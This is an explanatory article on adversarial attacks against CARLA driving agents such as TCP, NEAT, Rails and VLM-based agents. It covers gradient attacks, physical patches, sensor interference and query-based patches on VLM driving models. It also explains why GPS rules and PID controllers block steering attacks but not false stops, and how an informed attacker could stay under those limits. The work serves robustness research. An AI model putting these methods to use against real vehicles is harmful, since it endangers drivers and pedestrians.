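# How the success of adversarial attacks on driving agents depends on the agent, the environment and the driving situation

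## What is a driving agent, and when has an attack on it succeeded?

A driving agent is the complete system that turns a vehicle's sensor readings into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. It usually contains one or more neural networks, along with ordinary control code and hand-written rules. A small, deliberately chosen change to a neural network's input can make its output badly wrong, and an adversarial attack on a driving agent exploits this weakness. The attacker alters the sensor readings, most often the camera image, to make the vehicle stop, leave its lane or hit something.

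Researchers run most of these tests in simulation, because staging them with real cars is costly and sometimes dangerous. They usually use CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving built on a commercial game engine (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017). A server renders a town and computes the physics. The agent connects as a client, receives sensor readings and sends back commands. The first release had two towns, with 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of road, and 18 combinations of weather and light. Later versions added more numbered towns. Since 2019, research groups have submitted agents to the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition that scores how each agent drives set routes through traffic. Many of these agents come with open code and trained weights, which makes them convenient targets for attack studies.

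### One camera frame, four agents

Suppose the forward camera captures a town street with a pedestrian at the kerb and a junction ahead, where the route turns right.

The most direct design is a network that takes this frame and outputs the controls. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained one by imitation. They recorded about 14 hours of human driving and fitted a network to reproduce the driver's action from the image and a command. The command is either to follow the lane or to go straight, turn left or turn right at the next intersection. For the frame above, the network receives the pixels and the command to turn right, and returns numbers for steering, throttle and brake. It has no separate output about the pedestrian that anyone could check. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl, 2021) presented Rails, an agent that also outputs controls. Rails learned them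 from driving logs, by calculating the value of the possible actions at each recorded moment under the simplifying assumption that the agent's behaviour does not affect its surroundings.

Other networks output waypoints, the positions that the vehicle should occupy over the next few moments. *Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such agent, TCP. An image encoder condenses the frame into features. The agent combines these with its speed, the navigation command and the coordinates of the next route target, and a recurrent network generates the waypoints one after another. For the street above, they would form a curve to the right. The distances between consecutive waypoints give the desired speed, and their directions give the steering direction, or aim angle. Two PID controllers (feedback formulas that use the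 current error, its sum over time and its rate of change) convert the desired speed and aim angle into throttle, brake and steering. TCP also has a second branch that predicts the controls directly, and it blends the two outputs according to the situation. Wu and colleagues chose this design because waypoint agents with simple controllers tend to struggle in large turns, while direct-control agents can react late to a sudden obstacle.

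Rails and TCP are end-to-end agents, in which one jointly trained network turns sensor input into controls or a planned path. A modular agent divides the work among separate parts. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists these as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. In the simple modular agent from the original CARLA paper, one network labels every pixel as road, sidewalk, lane marking, dynamic object or miscellaneous static object, and the agent uses these labels to estimate its lane and a mask of obstacles. A second network predicts whether an intersection is near. A rule-based planner then selects one of five states (road-following, left turn, right turn, straight through the intersection, hazard stop) and sets waypoints for a PID controller. If the pedestrian steps off the kerb, the obstacle mask should change and the planner should switch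 to the hazard stop. Engineers can inspect each of these intermediate results, but an error in one part can still cause errors in later parts. In Kapse's example, a misclassified traffic light leads to a wrong plan and possibly a collision.

A VLM agent uses a vision-language model to turn the image into text before acting. For example, it might write that a person is about to cross and that the driver should slow down, and another component then has to convert that advice into braking. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) compares three such agents. Dolphins processes the frame at 336 by 336 pixels and writes a free description of the scene. OmniDrive writes conversational text that includes three-dimensional coordinates. LeapVAD first names the critical objects, here the pedestrian, and then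 decides through either a fast heuristic process or a slower analytic one.

Real agents mix these designs. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, went through the code and descriptions of nine open-source Leaderboard agents and recorded what each takes in and what its main network puts out. Five of the nine look like this:

| Agent | Year | Camera | LiDAR | Route command | GPS target | Network output |
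|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rails | 2021 | yes | no | yes | no | controls |
| NEAT | 2021 | yes | no | no | yes | waypoints |
| TCP | 2022 | yes | no | yes | yes | waypoints and controls |
| TransFuser | 2023 | yes | yes | no | yes | waypoints |
| InterFuser | 2023 | yes | yes | no | yes | waypoints |

LiDAR is a laser scanner that measures distances. A route command is a category such as "turn right", and a GPS target is the next point that the route passes through. All nine agents rely on camera images, so a visual attack can alter the input of every agent. Only three also use LiDAR. Six output waypoints, which allow other code to act after the network has finished. NEAT and TCP have GPS-based rules that can replace the network's direction with the direction of the next route point, and InterFuser has a safety controller that can restrict the planned motion.

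The newest entries in the table are from 2023, and the record of earlier agents' performance disappeared when the competition moved to another platform in 2025. Most closed-loop attack results therefore concern agents that are several years old.

### How an attacker alters the input

The oldest method changes the pixels of the image by a small, limited amount. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let x be the image, y the correct answer, θ the network's weights and L the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The gradient of L with respect to x shows, for every pixel value, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of that gradient and shifts every pixel value by the same amount, ε:

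x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Epsilon (ε) is the largest change an attack may make to any single pixel value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, an ε of 8 allows a change of up to about 3 per cent of the range. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that a larger ε makes an attack more likely to succeed and the change easier for a person to notice.

Such small shifts matter because there are so many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If every input moves by ε in the harmful direction, the sum moves by ε × m × n. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 values, so even a tiny ε can move the sum a lot. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel out.

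Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each round takes a step of size α and then brings the image back inside the limit:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

The symbol Π stands for that correction, the projection. For example, with a starting pixel value of 100, an ε of 8 and an α of 2, the value rises to 108 in four steps if the gradient keeps the same sign. The fifth step would bring it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. More steps make the attack stronger, so a network that withstands a short attack may still fail under a longer one. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), reliably estimating a network's robustness can take thousands of steps.

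These formulas come from image classification, where a correct label exists. To attack a driving agent, the attacker instead minimises a loss that expresses how the attacker wants the car to drive. To stop a car whose network outputs a brake value b between 0 and 1, Wong and colleagues minimised 1 − b. For networks that output waypoints, they minimised the sum of the waypoints' squared distances from the car, which is zero when every waypoint is at the car's position. To steer the car, they penalised differences between the predicted speed and direction and those the attacker wants.

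To change pixels throughout the image, an attacker needs access to the data between the camera and the network, whereas an adversarial patch needs only a surface that the camera will pass, such as a road, a wall or a billboard. The attacker creates the patch with the same kind of optimisation, but pixels inside the patch may take any colour and pixels outside it stay as they are. The patch cannot change once it is in place, so one pattern has to work at many distances and angles. Wong and colleagues therefore drove the target agent past the site several times, projected the patch into each recorded image in the right size and perspective, and optimised over all the images together. Fernandez and colleagues placed their patches on a bus shelter panel of one square metre and on a billboard of two metres by one. During optimisation, they shifted the patch at random by up to five pixels and varied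 its brightness by up to 10 per cent.

Attackers can also interfere with the camera itself. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two such attacks on TransFuser and InterFuser. In one, called Poltergeist, sound waves disturb the motion sensor of the camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. In the other, electromagnetic signals injected into the camera's circuits cover the picture with coloured strips. Neither attack requires knowledge of the network. Sahu and colleagues imitated both effects in software, so their results show how the agents respond to the damaged images, but not how easily someone could produce that damage on a moving car. They also tested a digital attack that adds ghost objects to the image, with ε set to 4 or 8.

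Other tests leave the sensors alone and make the road users around the agent behave awkwardly. The CARLA Leaderboard's routes include some of this. Its listed scenarios include merging traffic, contested intersections and pedestrians, and *Learning from All Vehicles* (2022) describes the conditions as "partially adversarial". The camera image is accurate in these tests, so a failure points to poor driving. When an attack is run on a Leaderboard route, the agent faces both the attack and the difficult traffic, and only a comparison with the same agent on the same route without the attack can separate their effects.

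### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD require the gradient, which an attacker can compute only with the network's weights. An attacker who has the weights is called a white-box attacker. White-box access is a realistic assumption for open-source agents, since anyone can download their weights. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and has to use another method.

One way to develop a patch is to query the agent. Fernandez and colleagues assumed an attacker who can submit images and read the answers. Their method makes two versions of the current patch, one with a random pattern added and one with the same pattern subtracted. It then queries the model with both and checks which answer is closer in meaning to a chosen unsafe sentence. With two queries per pattern, 20 patterns per round and 150 rounds, one patch takes about 6,000 queries.

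An attacker who cannot even query the target can build the perturbation on a substitute network and rely on it also working against the target, which is called transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that networks with different architectures and training data often misclassify the same adversarial example. Transferred attacks are usually weaker, however. An image classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks kept 46 per cent accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64 per cent against black-box and transfer attacks. Sahu and colleagues assumed this most restricted attacker, who uses either a substitute network or a fixed manipulation such as blur.

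The label "white-box" can be misleading for driving agents. The attacker in Wong and colleagues' study knows the weights of the network that processes camera images, but has no access to the controllers, the hand-written rules or the other sensor inputs. An agent that withstands this attacker might still fail against someone who has read the rest of its code. Wong and colleagues propose that future studies also define what the attacker knows about those parts.

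### From a wrong output to a collision

An attacker might place a patch on a straight road to steer a car into the oncoming lane. Such an attack can succeed at several levels, and studies differ in which level they count as success.

An attack first changes the network's output, for example by bending the waypoints to the left or making a VLM agent recommend a left turn. This may not change the command sent to the car. Wong and colleagues' steering patches shifted TCP's aim angle while the steering command stayed close to normal. If the command does change, the car may drift within its lane without breaking any rule. Sahu and colleagues measure this drift as the distance in metres between the vehicle and the centre of its lane. Once the car crosses the lane boundary, the Leaderboard records an infraction. A collision also requires another road user or an object in the way.

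Stopping attacks don't fit this ladder well. A car that stops on an empty street has hit nothing and broken no traffic rule that the Leaderboard penalises. Wong and colleagues therefore counted their stopping attacks as successful when the vehicle stopped and failed to complete its route. The same stop could be far more dangerous than the score indicates on a fast road with traffic behind.

Reaching the upper levels requires a closed-loop test, in which the agent's commands move the car and determine the next camera frame. A small steering error can then grow, because it leads to an unfamiliar view and a further error. It can also vanish if the agent recovers after the patch has left the picture. Neither can happen in an open-loop test, which uses fixed recordings. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026), for example, attacks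 driving models on recorded scenes from the BDD100K and nuScenes datasets and evaluates the attack with a word-overlap measure. Such results show that an answer changed, but not what a car would have done.

The study by Fernandez and colleagues falls between the two. They describe their CARLA experiments as closed-loop but report neither infractions nor collisions. Instead, they score the recommended action in 8 to 12 frames per approach, taken half a second apart. Their attack success rate is the share of frames in which the model recommends the action the attacker intended.

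A rate per frame and a rate per run can differ widely for the same data. Suppose an attack yields 70 wrong frames in ten runs of ten frames each, a rate of 70 per cent per frame. The share of runs with at least one error is also 70 per cent if the errors fill seven runs completely, but it is 100 per cent if every run contains seven wrong frames. The error rate without an attack also matters, because the three VLM agents recommended an inappropriate action in 3.8 to 6.3 per cent of frames even without a patch.

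### The driving score

The Leaderboard condenses a closed-loop run into one number, the driving score. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* define it for each route as

DS = R × P

where R is the percentage of the route's length that the agent completes and P is an infraction penalty. P starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a fixed factor. With a collisions with pedestrians, b with vehicles and c with static objects, d red lights run and e stop signs run,

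P = 0.50ᵃ × 0.60ᵇ × 0.65ᶜ × 0.70ᵈ × 0.80ᵉ

An agent that completes the whole route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. Driving off the road has no penalty factor, but the distance driven off-road does not count towards route completion. The simulation ends the route early if the agent strays more than 30 metres from it or stays blocked for 180 simulated seconds.

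Different failures can produce the same driving score. A car scores 50 × 1 = 50 if a patch stops it halfway along an otherwise faultless route, and 100 × 0.5 = 50 if it finishes the route but hits a pedestrian. An attack can even raise the score. The agent that scored 42 in the first example would have scored 50 if an attack had stopped it at the halfway point, before its collision and red-light violation. A drop in driving score is therefore little evidence of danger unless the study also reports R, P and the infractions behind them. The overall score is the mean of the route scores, which generally differs from mean R times mean P.

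Competitors were deliberately stopping early to gain points. In March 2025 the organisers responded with version 2.1, which has a new penalty formula. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives it as P = 1 / (1 + the sum of the coefficients of all infractions). A collision with a vehicle now has a coefficient of 0.7 and running a red light 0.4, so the example above scores 100 / 2.1, or 47.6. Stopping halfway would therefore gain 2.4 points instead of 8, leaving aside the new penalties for slow driving. Wong and colleagues and Sahu and colleagues all used version 1.0, so their results reflect the older penalty, which multiplies the coefficients.

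## Does fooling the neural network make the car misbehave?

Wong and colleagues attacked TCP, NEAT and Rails using the weights, code and settings that the developers submitted to the CARLA Leaderboard. They recorded both what each network predicted and what the car did. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. Patches designed to steer the car out of its lane changed the direction that TCP and NEAT predicted, but both cars stayed in their lanes.

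### One straight road and one right turn

Wong and colleagues mapped the straight stretches, bends and intersections of Town 2, an urban map in CARLA, and picked one straight road and one right turn. Without a patch, all three agents drove both without an infraction. This check was necessary because the agents also fail without a patch, so a stop on an unchecked route would be weak evidence that the patch caused it. In Leaderboard results that Wu and colleagues collected in May 2022, NEAT got stuck about 5.2 times per kilometre, TCP 0.56 times and Rails 0.47 times.

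Wong and colleagues optimised separate patches for each agent and goal, using camera images from five drives along the straight road or eight through the turn, where the view varies more. They ran 500 rounds of a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The stopping attacks used one patch of 4 square metres, while the steering attacks used two patches of 6 square metres and a more elaborate optimisation procedure. That procedure concentrated on the first frames of the approach and added later frames as the patches began to work.

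A stopping attack succeeded if it kept the car from completing its route. Steering attacks had to cause a lane infraction, either by sending the car left into the oncoming lane on the straight road or by making it accelerate straight ahead and miss the right turn.

On the straight road, the stopping patch made TCP stop in all three trials. A patch of random noise did not, so an odd-looking object on the road was not enough to stop it. A patch optimised without correcting for the simulator's lighting did not stop it either. NEAT and Rails also stopped in front of their patches.

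All the steering patches failed at first. On the straight road, TCP's aim angle swung to the left, but the agent sent no command to turn left. On the bend, the patches made TCP and NEAT predict a weaker right turn than usual, but the steering commands stayed close to those of an undisturbed drive.

A patch might fail only because it is weak. To check this, Wong and colleagues bypassed the network and set the aim angle by hand to a constant left turn. The cars still kept their lane, so something between the aim angle and the steering wheel was cancelling the error. It would also have cancelled the error from a stronger patch aimed at the waypoints.

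### From waypoints to a steering command

*NEAT* (Chitta, Prakash and Geiger, 2021) describes an agent with three cameras and a network that predicts four future waypoints. For each waypoint, the agent averages nine estimates from a small grid of points around the car.

The exact procedure for turning these waypoints into a steering command is in *Supplementary Material for NEAT* (Chitta, Prakash and Geiger, 2021). The agent first finds the waypoint closest to 4 metres from the car and calculates its direction, which is the aim angle. It then calculates a "backup aim", the direction of the next GPS target on the route. A rule chooses between the two angles:

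use the GPS direction if |α_network − α_GPS| > 0.2 or α_GPS < α_network; otherwise use the network's direction

The supplement does not give a unit for the 0.2. It would be about 11.5 degrees if the unit is radians, or 18 degrees if it is a fraction of 90 degrees, the scale that Wong and colleagues' steering loss uses for the aim angle. The comparison α_GPS < α_network presumably uses each direction's deviation from straight ahead, so that the agent takes the gentler turn, but the pseudo-code does not specify this.

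The chosen angle goes to a PID controller. If e is that angle, measured from the car's current heading, the steering command at step t is

steerₜ = K_P · eₜ + K_I · (mean of e over the last 40 steps) + K_D · (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

The first term responds to the current angle. The mean replaces the sum over time in the general PID formula and responds to angles that persist. The last term, written here in its usual step-by-step form, responds to sudden changes. NEAT's steering controller uses K_P = 0.75, K_I = 0.75 and K_D = 0.3, and Wu and colleagues adopted the same values for TCP. A steering value of −1 means fully left and +1 means fully right.

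TCP also has a GPS-based rule, although Wu and colleagues' paper does not mention it. Wong and colleagues report that the rule applies when the waypoints point too far away from the next GPS target, and that each agent has its own limits on deviation and distance. Such a rule is easy to overlook. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, uses TCP as its base model partly because of TCP's "minimal reliance on extra modules".

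### A network that points 20 degrees left

An invented example with NEAT's published numbers illustrates the rule. A car has been driving straight, so all its recent angles are zero. A patch comes into view, and the network's aim angle jumps to 20 degrees left. The next route point is 1 degree to the right. As fractions of 90 degrees, these angles are −0.222 and +0.011.

Without the rule, the controller receives −0.222. The three terms are −0.167, −0.004 and −0.067, which add up to a steering command of −0.24, about a quarter of the way to full left. If the angle stays at 20 degrees, the command weakens to −0.18 at the next step, because the angle is no longer changing. It then grows as more steps at this angle enter the 40-step average, eventually reaching −0.33. This steering would soon take a car on a straight road into the oncoming lane.

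With the rule, the agent first compares the two directions. They differ by 0.233, or by 0.37 if the angles are in radians, and both values exceed 0.2. The agent therefore discards the network's direction and passes +0.011 to the controller, which returns a steering command of +0.01. The car continues straight ahead, with its steering almost unchanged, even though the patch moved the aim angle by 20 degrees.

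Once an error exceeds the limit, making it larger doesn't help the attacker. This is why the constant left turn that Wong and colleagues injected was no more successful than their patches.

### What happened without the rules

Wong and colleagues then switched the hand-written rules off and repeated the steering tests.

| Agent | Source of the wrong direction | Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | steering patches | on | stayed in lane |
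| TCP | steering patches | off | left its lane |
| NEAT | steering patches | on | stayed in lane |
| NEAT | steering patches, right turn | off | stayed in lane |
| TCP and NEAT | constant injected angle | on | stayed in lane |
| TCP and NEAT | constant injected angle | off | left their lane |

The TCP results are clear. The same patches failed with the rules and succeeded without them, so the rules made the difference.

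The results for NEAT are harder to interpret. With the rules off, the car still took the right turn despite the patches, and Wong and colleagues think its PID controller was the likely reason. But when they injected a constant angle, the car left its lane even though it had the same controller. Their general conclusion that PID controllers can override a network's prediction fits the patch test but not the injection test.

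The PID formula may explain this. It converts a series of angles into a steering command that depends on how large the angles are and how long they last. It contains no information about the route, so it cannot reject a wrong direction. The injected angle pointed left and never changed. The patches on the turn had a much milder effect because the aim angle still pointed right, only less sharply.

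Suppose a bend requires an aim angle of 30 degrees to the right and the car has held it for 40 steps, so the controller's command is 0.50. A patch then reduces the angle by a third, to 20 degrees, for ten steps. The command falls by only a fifth, to 0.40, because the average still contains 30 of the earlier, larger angles. The car will run slightly wide, but an undisturbed network would respond to the new camera view with a sharper right turn. An injected angle removes this correction because it stays the same whatever the camera shows.

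Chitta and colleagues saw a related effect without any attack. When they trained NEAT with two waypoints instead of four, the waypoints did not bend sharply enough for the PID controller to carry out certain manoeuvres. An attack that bends the waypoints only slightly may therefore also fail to make the car turn.

Two other features of NEAT may have weakened the patches. The network, like the rule, takes the GPS target as an input, so the waypoints depend partly on information that the patch cannot change. NEAT also steers by the waypoint closest to 4 metres from the car, whereas the patches were optimised for the average direction of all the waypoints, so some of the optimisation may have gone into bending waypoints that do not affect the steering. Wong and colleagues did not run tests that would distinguish between these explanations.

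### How far the protection of TCP extends

Wong and colleagues calculated from the routes of all the Leaderboard's driving scenarios that the GPS-based rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 per cent of the locations in Town 2. They did not test attacks at each location, and they give no equivalent figure for NEAT. Attacks could also fail in the remaining locations, because a patch would still have to fool the network for long enough and the resulting error would have to get through the controller.

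Whether "impossible" is accurate also depends on how TCP blends its waypoint branch with its control branch, which predicts the controls directly. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, the branch better suited to the situation had a weight of 70 per cent and the other 30 per cent. In the version they submitted to the Leaderboard, the branches had equal weight on straight stretches, and the control branch steered alone in turns. The agent treats the car as turning if half of its steering values over the past second exceeded 0.1 in either direction.

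Wong and colleagues analyse TCP through its waypoints but do not discuss the control branch. The GPS-based rule, as they describe it, corrects the direction of the waypoints but would not correct a steering value that the control branch predicted from the same manipulated image. Setting the aim angle by hand does not test steering through the control branch either. A patch optimised against both branches might therefore steer TCP in places where a patch aimed at the waypoints cannot, so the 30 per cent is best read as a limit on attacks through the waypoints.

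The control branch may also explain part of the original failure. In the example above, a controller command of −0.24 would shrink to −0.12 if the control branch predicted straight ahead and the two were weighted equally. But this cannot explain all of the failure, because the patches pushed TCP out of its lane once the rules were turned off.

### Why a false stop gets through

NEAT's code does not use GPS to check braking decisions. According to the NEAT supplement, the agent sets the throttle to 0 and the brake to 1 if the network detects a red light, the desired speed is below 0.4, or the desired speed is too low compared with the current speed. The desired speed is the average distance between consecutive waypoints. If the waypoints normally lie 2 metres apart and a patch pulls them all to within a few centimetres of the car, the average falls almost to zero. The agent then brakes fully,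 and no later step in the code checks whether there was a reason to stop.

An attacker might also be able to exploit the red-light check. NEAT classifies 512 points in an area ahead of the car and to its right, and brakes if it classifies even one of them as a red light. Wong and colleagues did not need to exploit this, since moving the waypoints was enough.

TCP also favors braking. In the Leaderboard version, Wu and colleagues averaged the steering of the two branches on straight stretches but always used the higher of the two brake values, so an attacker can make the car brake by fooling only one branch. Rails outputs the controls directly, so a false brake value from its network reaches the car without passing through a waypoint controller or a GPS-based rule.

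These choices make sense in ordinary driving. A GPS target shows where the car should go, but the car may have to wait for a pedestrian or a red light that only the cameras can detect. A rule that released the brake whenever the route continued would be dangerous. Developers therefore tend to let any sign of danger stop the car, which also makes it easier for an attacker to stop it.

The two attacks also develop differently in a closed loop. A stopped car keeps the patch in front of its camera at the same distance and angle, so the false prediction can continue indefinitely. When a car starts to leave its lane, the camera's angle to the patch and the road changes in every frame. A steering patch must therefore keep working as the view changes, and it can only do so until the car passes it.

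Some agents have a rule that might limit false stops. Wu and colleagues note that agents with LiDAR often crawl forward after standing still for a long time if they detect no obstacle ahead. None of the three agents that Wong and colleagues attacked uses LiDAR, so their results do not show whether crawling would carry a car past a patch that made it stop.

### What the rules cost in ordinary driving

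A GPS-based rule does not account for why the network's direction differs from that of the route point. If a van is parked in the lane, a correct prediction might also point 20 degrees left while the next route point lies straight ahead. NEAT's rule would replace this prediction just as it replaces the attacker's, and the car would continue towards the van unless it braked.

The next route point can also be a poor indication of which way the road goes. Chitta and colleagues mention that these points may be hundreds of metres apart. Suppose the route turns right at a junction 20 metres ahead and the next point is 30 metres down the side street. From the car, that point is 56 degrees to the right. If the network correctly predicted straight ahead, its prediction would exceed the limit, and the published rule would steer the car right before it reached the junction. TCP's additional distance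 limit may prevent some of these errors.

The Leaderboard adds a random error with a standard deviation of 50 centimetres to each GPS axis, according to *Supplementary Material for TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022). A sideways error of 50 centimetres changes the direction to a route point by about half a degree if the point is 50 metres away, and by almost 6 degrees if it is 5 metres away.

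Wong and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, as evidence that GPS-based rules cause driving errors even without an attack. A developer who removed the rule to prevent these errors might improve the agent's ordinary driving but expose it to steering attacks. Driving scores measured without attacks would show only the improvement.

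A PID controller that responds weakly to waypoints can weaken a false turn caused by an attack, but it can also make the car follow a correct turn badly. Wu and colleagues compared two agents that differed only in their output and the training that went with it. One predicted controls directly, and the other predicted waypoints for a PID controller to follow. The waypoint agent hit fixed objects 0.77 times per kilometre, against 0.23 times for the direct agent, and 64 per cent of these collisions happened in turns. Wu and colleagues attribute this to PID controllers following the planned path poorly. However, the waypoint agent hit other vehicles less often, 0.85 times per kilometre against 1.25.

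Developers can change this response without retraining the network. *Tuning the feedback controller gains is a simple way to improve autonomous driving performance* (2024) raised K_P in TCP's speed controller from 5 to 11 and lowered K_I from 0.5 to 0.1. Such a change could also alter how strongly an attack affects the car, but Wong and colleagues tested only the settings the developers had submitted.

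### The same gap in object detection

Researchers had already found that, in driving systems built from separate parts, a network error does not always lead to a driving error. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, examined attacks that hide an object, such as a stop sign or a pedestrian, from the detection network. Earlier studies had mostly measured how often the detector missed the object. Wang and colleagues tested three of these attacks and four popular detectors in a model of the whole system, with object tracking, planning, control and a driving scenario, and measured success by outcomes such as collision rates.

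They concluded that the existing attacks had limitations that kept them from strongly affecting the whole system. A simple case shows how. A car that approaches a stop sign at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If an attack hides the sign between 40 and 15 metres away, the detector fails over most of the approach, but the car still has time to stop when the sign reappears. A tracker makes the attack even harder, because it usually keeps a record of an object for a while after the detector loses it.

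An attacker who hides a stop sign has to keep the car from braking until it is too late, and a few correct detections at the right moment can defeat the attempt. An attacker who wants the car to stop is instead helped by every module that can trigger braking.

An attacker might adapt by taking the rest of the driving system into account when optimising the pattern, as Wang and colleagues did with their own attack, SysAdv. When an attack fails to make the car misbehave, the reason may therefore be that it was designed only to fool the network.

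In a later review, *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri expect errors to spread more readily. The review covers 237 works published up to May 2025 and argues that a weakness in perception "rarely remains isolated", because planning and control use perception's output directly and may amplify the error. The stopping attacks on TCP, NEAT and Rails fit this description, but the steering attacks on TCP and NEAT do not. The review also reports that neural networks increasingly supplement or replace rule-based and PID controllers. If developers remove the hand-written checks in the process, the description may fit future agents better than it fits TCP and NEAT.

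### Attackers and agents that Wong and colleagues did not test

Unlike the attacker in these experiments, someone who had read NEAT's supplement could look for errors that stay within the limit. Suppose the next route point in a bend lies 30 degrees to the right and the network would normally predict 25 degrees. A patch that reduces the prediction to 13 degrees leaves a difference of 17 degrees, which is just allowed if the limit is 18. The GPS direction is also the sharper of the two, so the rule would use the network's direction. The car would then turn too little, and whether it left its lane would depend on its speed, the width of the road and how long the patch kept working.

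An attacker who knows the rule can do less on a straight road. If the rule always selects the gentler turn, the agent will steer toward a route point straight ahead rather than follow a false turn. The attacker would therefore do better to choose a bend, or a place where the next route point lies in a misleading direction.

An attacker could also manipulate the GPS signal. Wong and colleagues assumed that nobody could change it, and the protection depends entirely on this assumption. If the GPS readings were false, the rule itself could replace a correct prediction with a wrong direction. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues consider methods for detecting and countering such attacks relatively mature, but TCP and NEAT would have to include them to benefit.

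Rails would have been the most informative agent for a steering test because its network outputs the steering value directly, with no waypoints for a GPS-based rule to correct. If such rules protected TCP, a steering patch should be more likely to work on Rails. Wong and colleagues list patch settings for a stopping attack on Rails but none for a steering attack, and they report no steering result.

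They also left out agents that combine cameras with LiDAR, such as TransFuser. Its published controller steers by the waypoints alone and has no rule that substitutes the GPS direction. The controller also responds more strongly than NEAT's, with a K_P of 1.25 instead of 0.75 and an average over 20 steps instead of 40. On the scale of the earlier example, a sudden error of 20 degrees to the left would produce a steering command of −0.35, compared with −0.24 for NEAT without its rule. Protection against a false turn would have to come from TransFuser's network and its additional sensor data, since the code after the network provides little.

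## Are end-to-end agents easier to attack than modular ones?

Wong and colleagues showed that hand-written rules and PID controllers can keep a network's error from affecting the steering. Modular agents usually have more of these rules and controllers than end-to-end agents, so they might be harder to attack.

Each part of a modular agent produces an output that other code can check. For example, a planner can ignore a pedestrian who appears in only one frame, or compare the detected lane with a map. Hand-written parts also make an attack harder to compute. An attacker who knows the weights of an end-to-end network can follow the gradient from the steering value back to the pixels. A rule such as "brake if an obstacle is in the lane" has no useful gradient, because a slight change to a pixel almost never changes the decision. The attacker has to target an earlier output, such as the obstacle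 mask, and hope that the rest of the agent reacts as intended.

End-to-end agents may be harder to attack because modular agents lose information between their parts. Kapse notes that an object detector typically passes on only a box and a class label. If the label is wrong, the planner can't check it against the rest of the scene. An end-to-end network processes the whole image and may learn to ignore a misleading cue. If the human drivers in its training data always drove past a bus with a traffic light painted on its side, a network trained to imitate them would tend to do the same. However, this only helps with cues that resemble the training data, and attackers optimise adversarial patches to find patterns that the network still responds to.

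### Steering networks on their own

Much of the early evidence concerns end-to-end networks with no other code. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020) adapted five attacks and four defences from image classification to three networks that predict a steering angle. It found that steering networks are also highly vulnerable, which had been uncertain because a small change that flips a classifier's answer may shift a steering angle only slightly. More than one network design was vulnerable, so a poor choice of network is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) had already shown that such errors can cause lane violations and crashes in CARLA.

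A steering angle is not simply right or wrong, so researchers have to choose how large an error counts as a successful attack. *UniAda* (2026) presents an attack that uses a single perturbation for a whole sequence of images and disturbs both steering and speed. The attack caused steering errors of more than 3.5 degrees in 96.3 per cent of the images.

The effect of such an error on a car depends on details that a success rate per image leaves out. Suppose a car is 1.8 metres wide, has 2.9 metres between its axles and drives at 10 metres per second in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane. If its front wheels stay 3.5 degrees off course and nothing corrects them, it crosses the lane boundary after about 9 metres. If the 3.5 degrees refer to the steering wheel, which typically turns about 15 times as far as the front wheels, the car needs about 35 metres. If the front wheels are off to the left in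 one frame and to the right in the next, at 20 frames per second, the car drifts only about 5 centimetres in 9 metres. The error measured on recorded images would be 3.5 degrees in all three cases.

### Attacking one part of a modular agent

*Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping* (Dinashi, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, combines tests on fixed data with closed-loop driving. It describes attacks on an agent in CARLA that consists of two networks. A lane detector marks the lane in the camera image, and a steering network predicts a steering angle from the image and this lane mask.

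Dinashi applied white-box FGSM and PGD attacks at different points to see which network was more vulnerable. In one configuration, which the thesis calls leakage, the altered image also reached the steering network. This comes closest to a real attack on the camera, since both networks would normally receive the same image. The closed-loop tests measured attack success rate and time to failure.

Attacks on the steering network consistently made the agent fail quickly, while attacks on the lane detector needed a much larger ε to have a comparable effect. This may be because the steering network can still use the original image when only the lane mask is wrong, whereas no later component can compensate for an error in the steering network itself. The mask also consists of many pixels, so a few errors may hardly change the shape of the lane.

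The offline tests point to the same weakness. Gradient-based perturbations increased the steering error by orders of magnitude, while random noise of the same size had a negligible effect. But the size of the error in an open-loop test does not show when the car would leave its lane.

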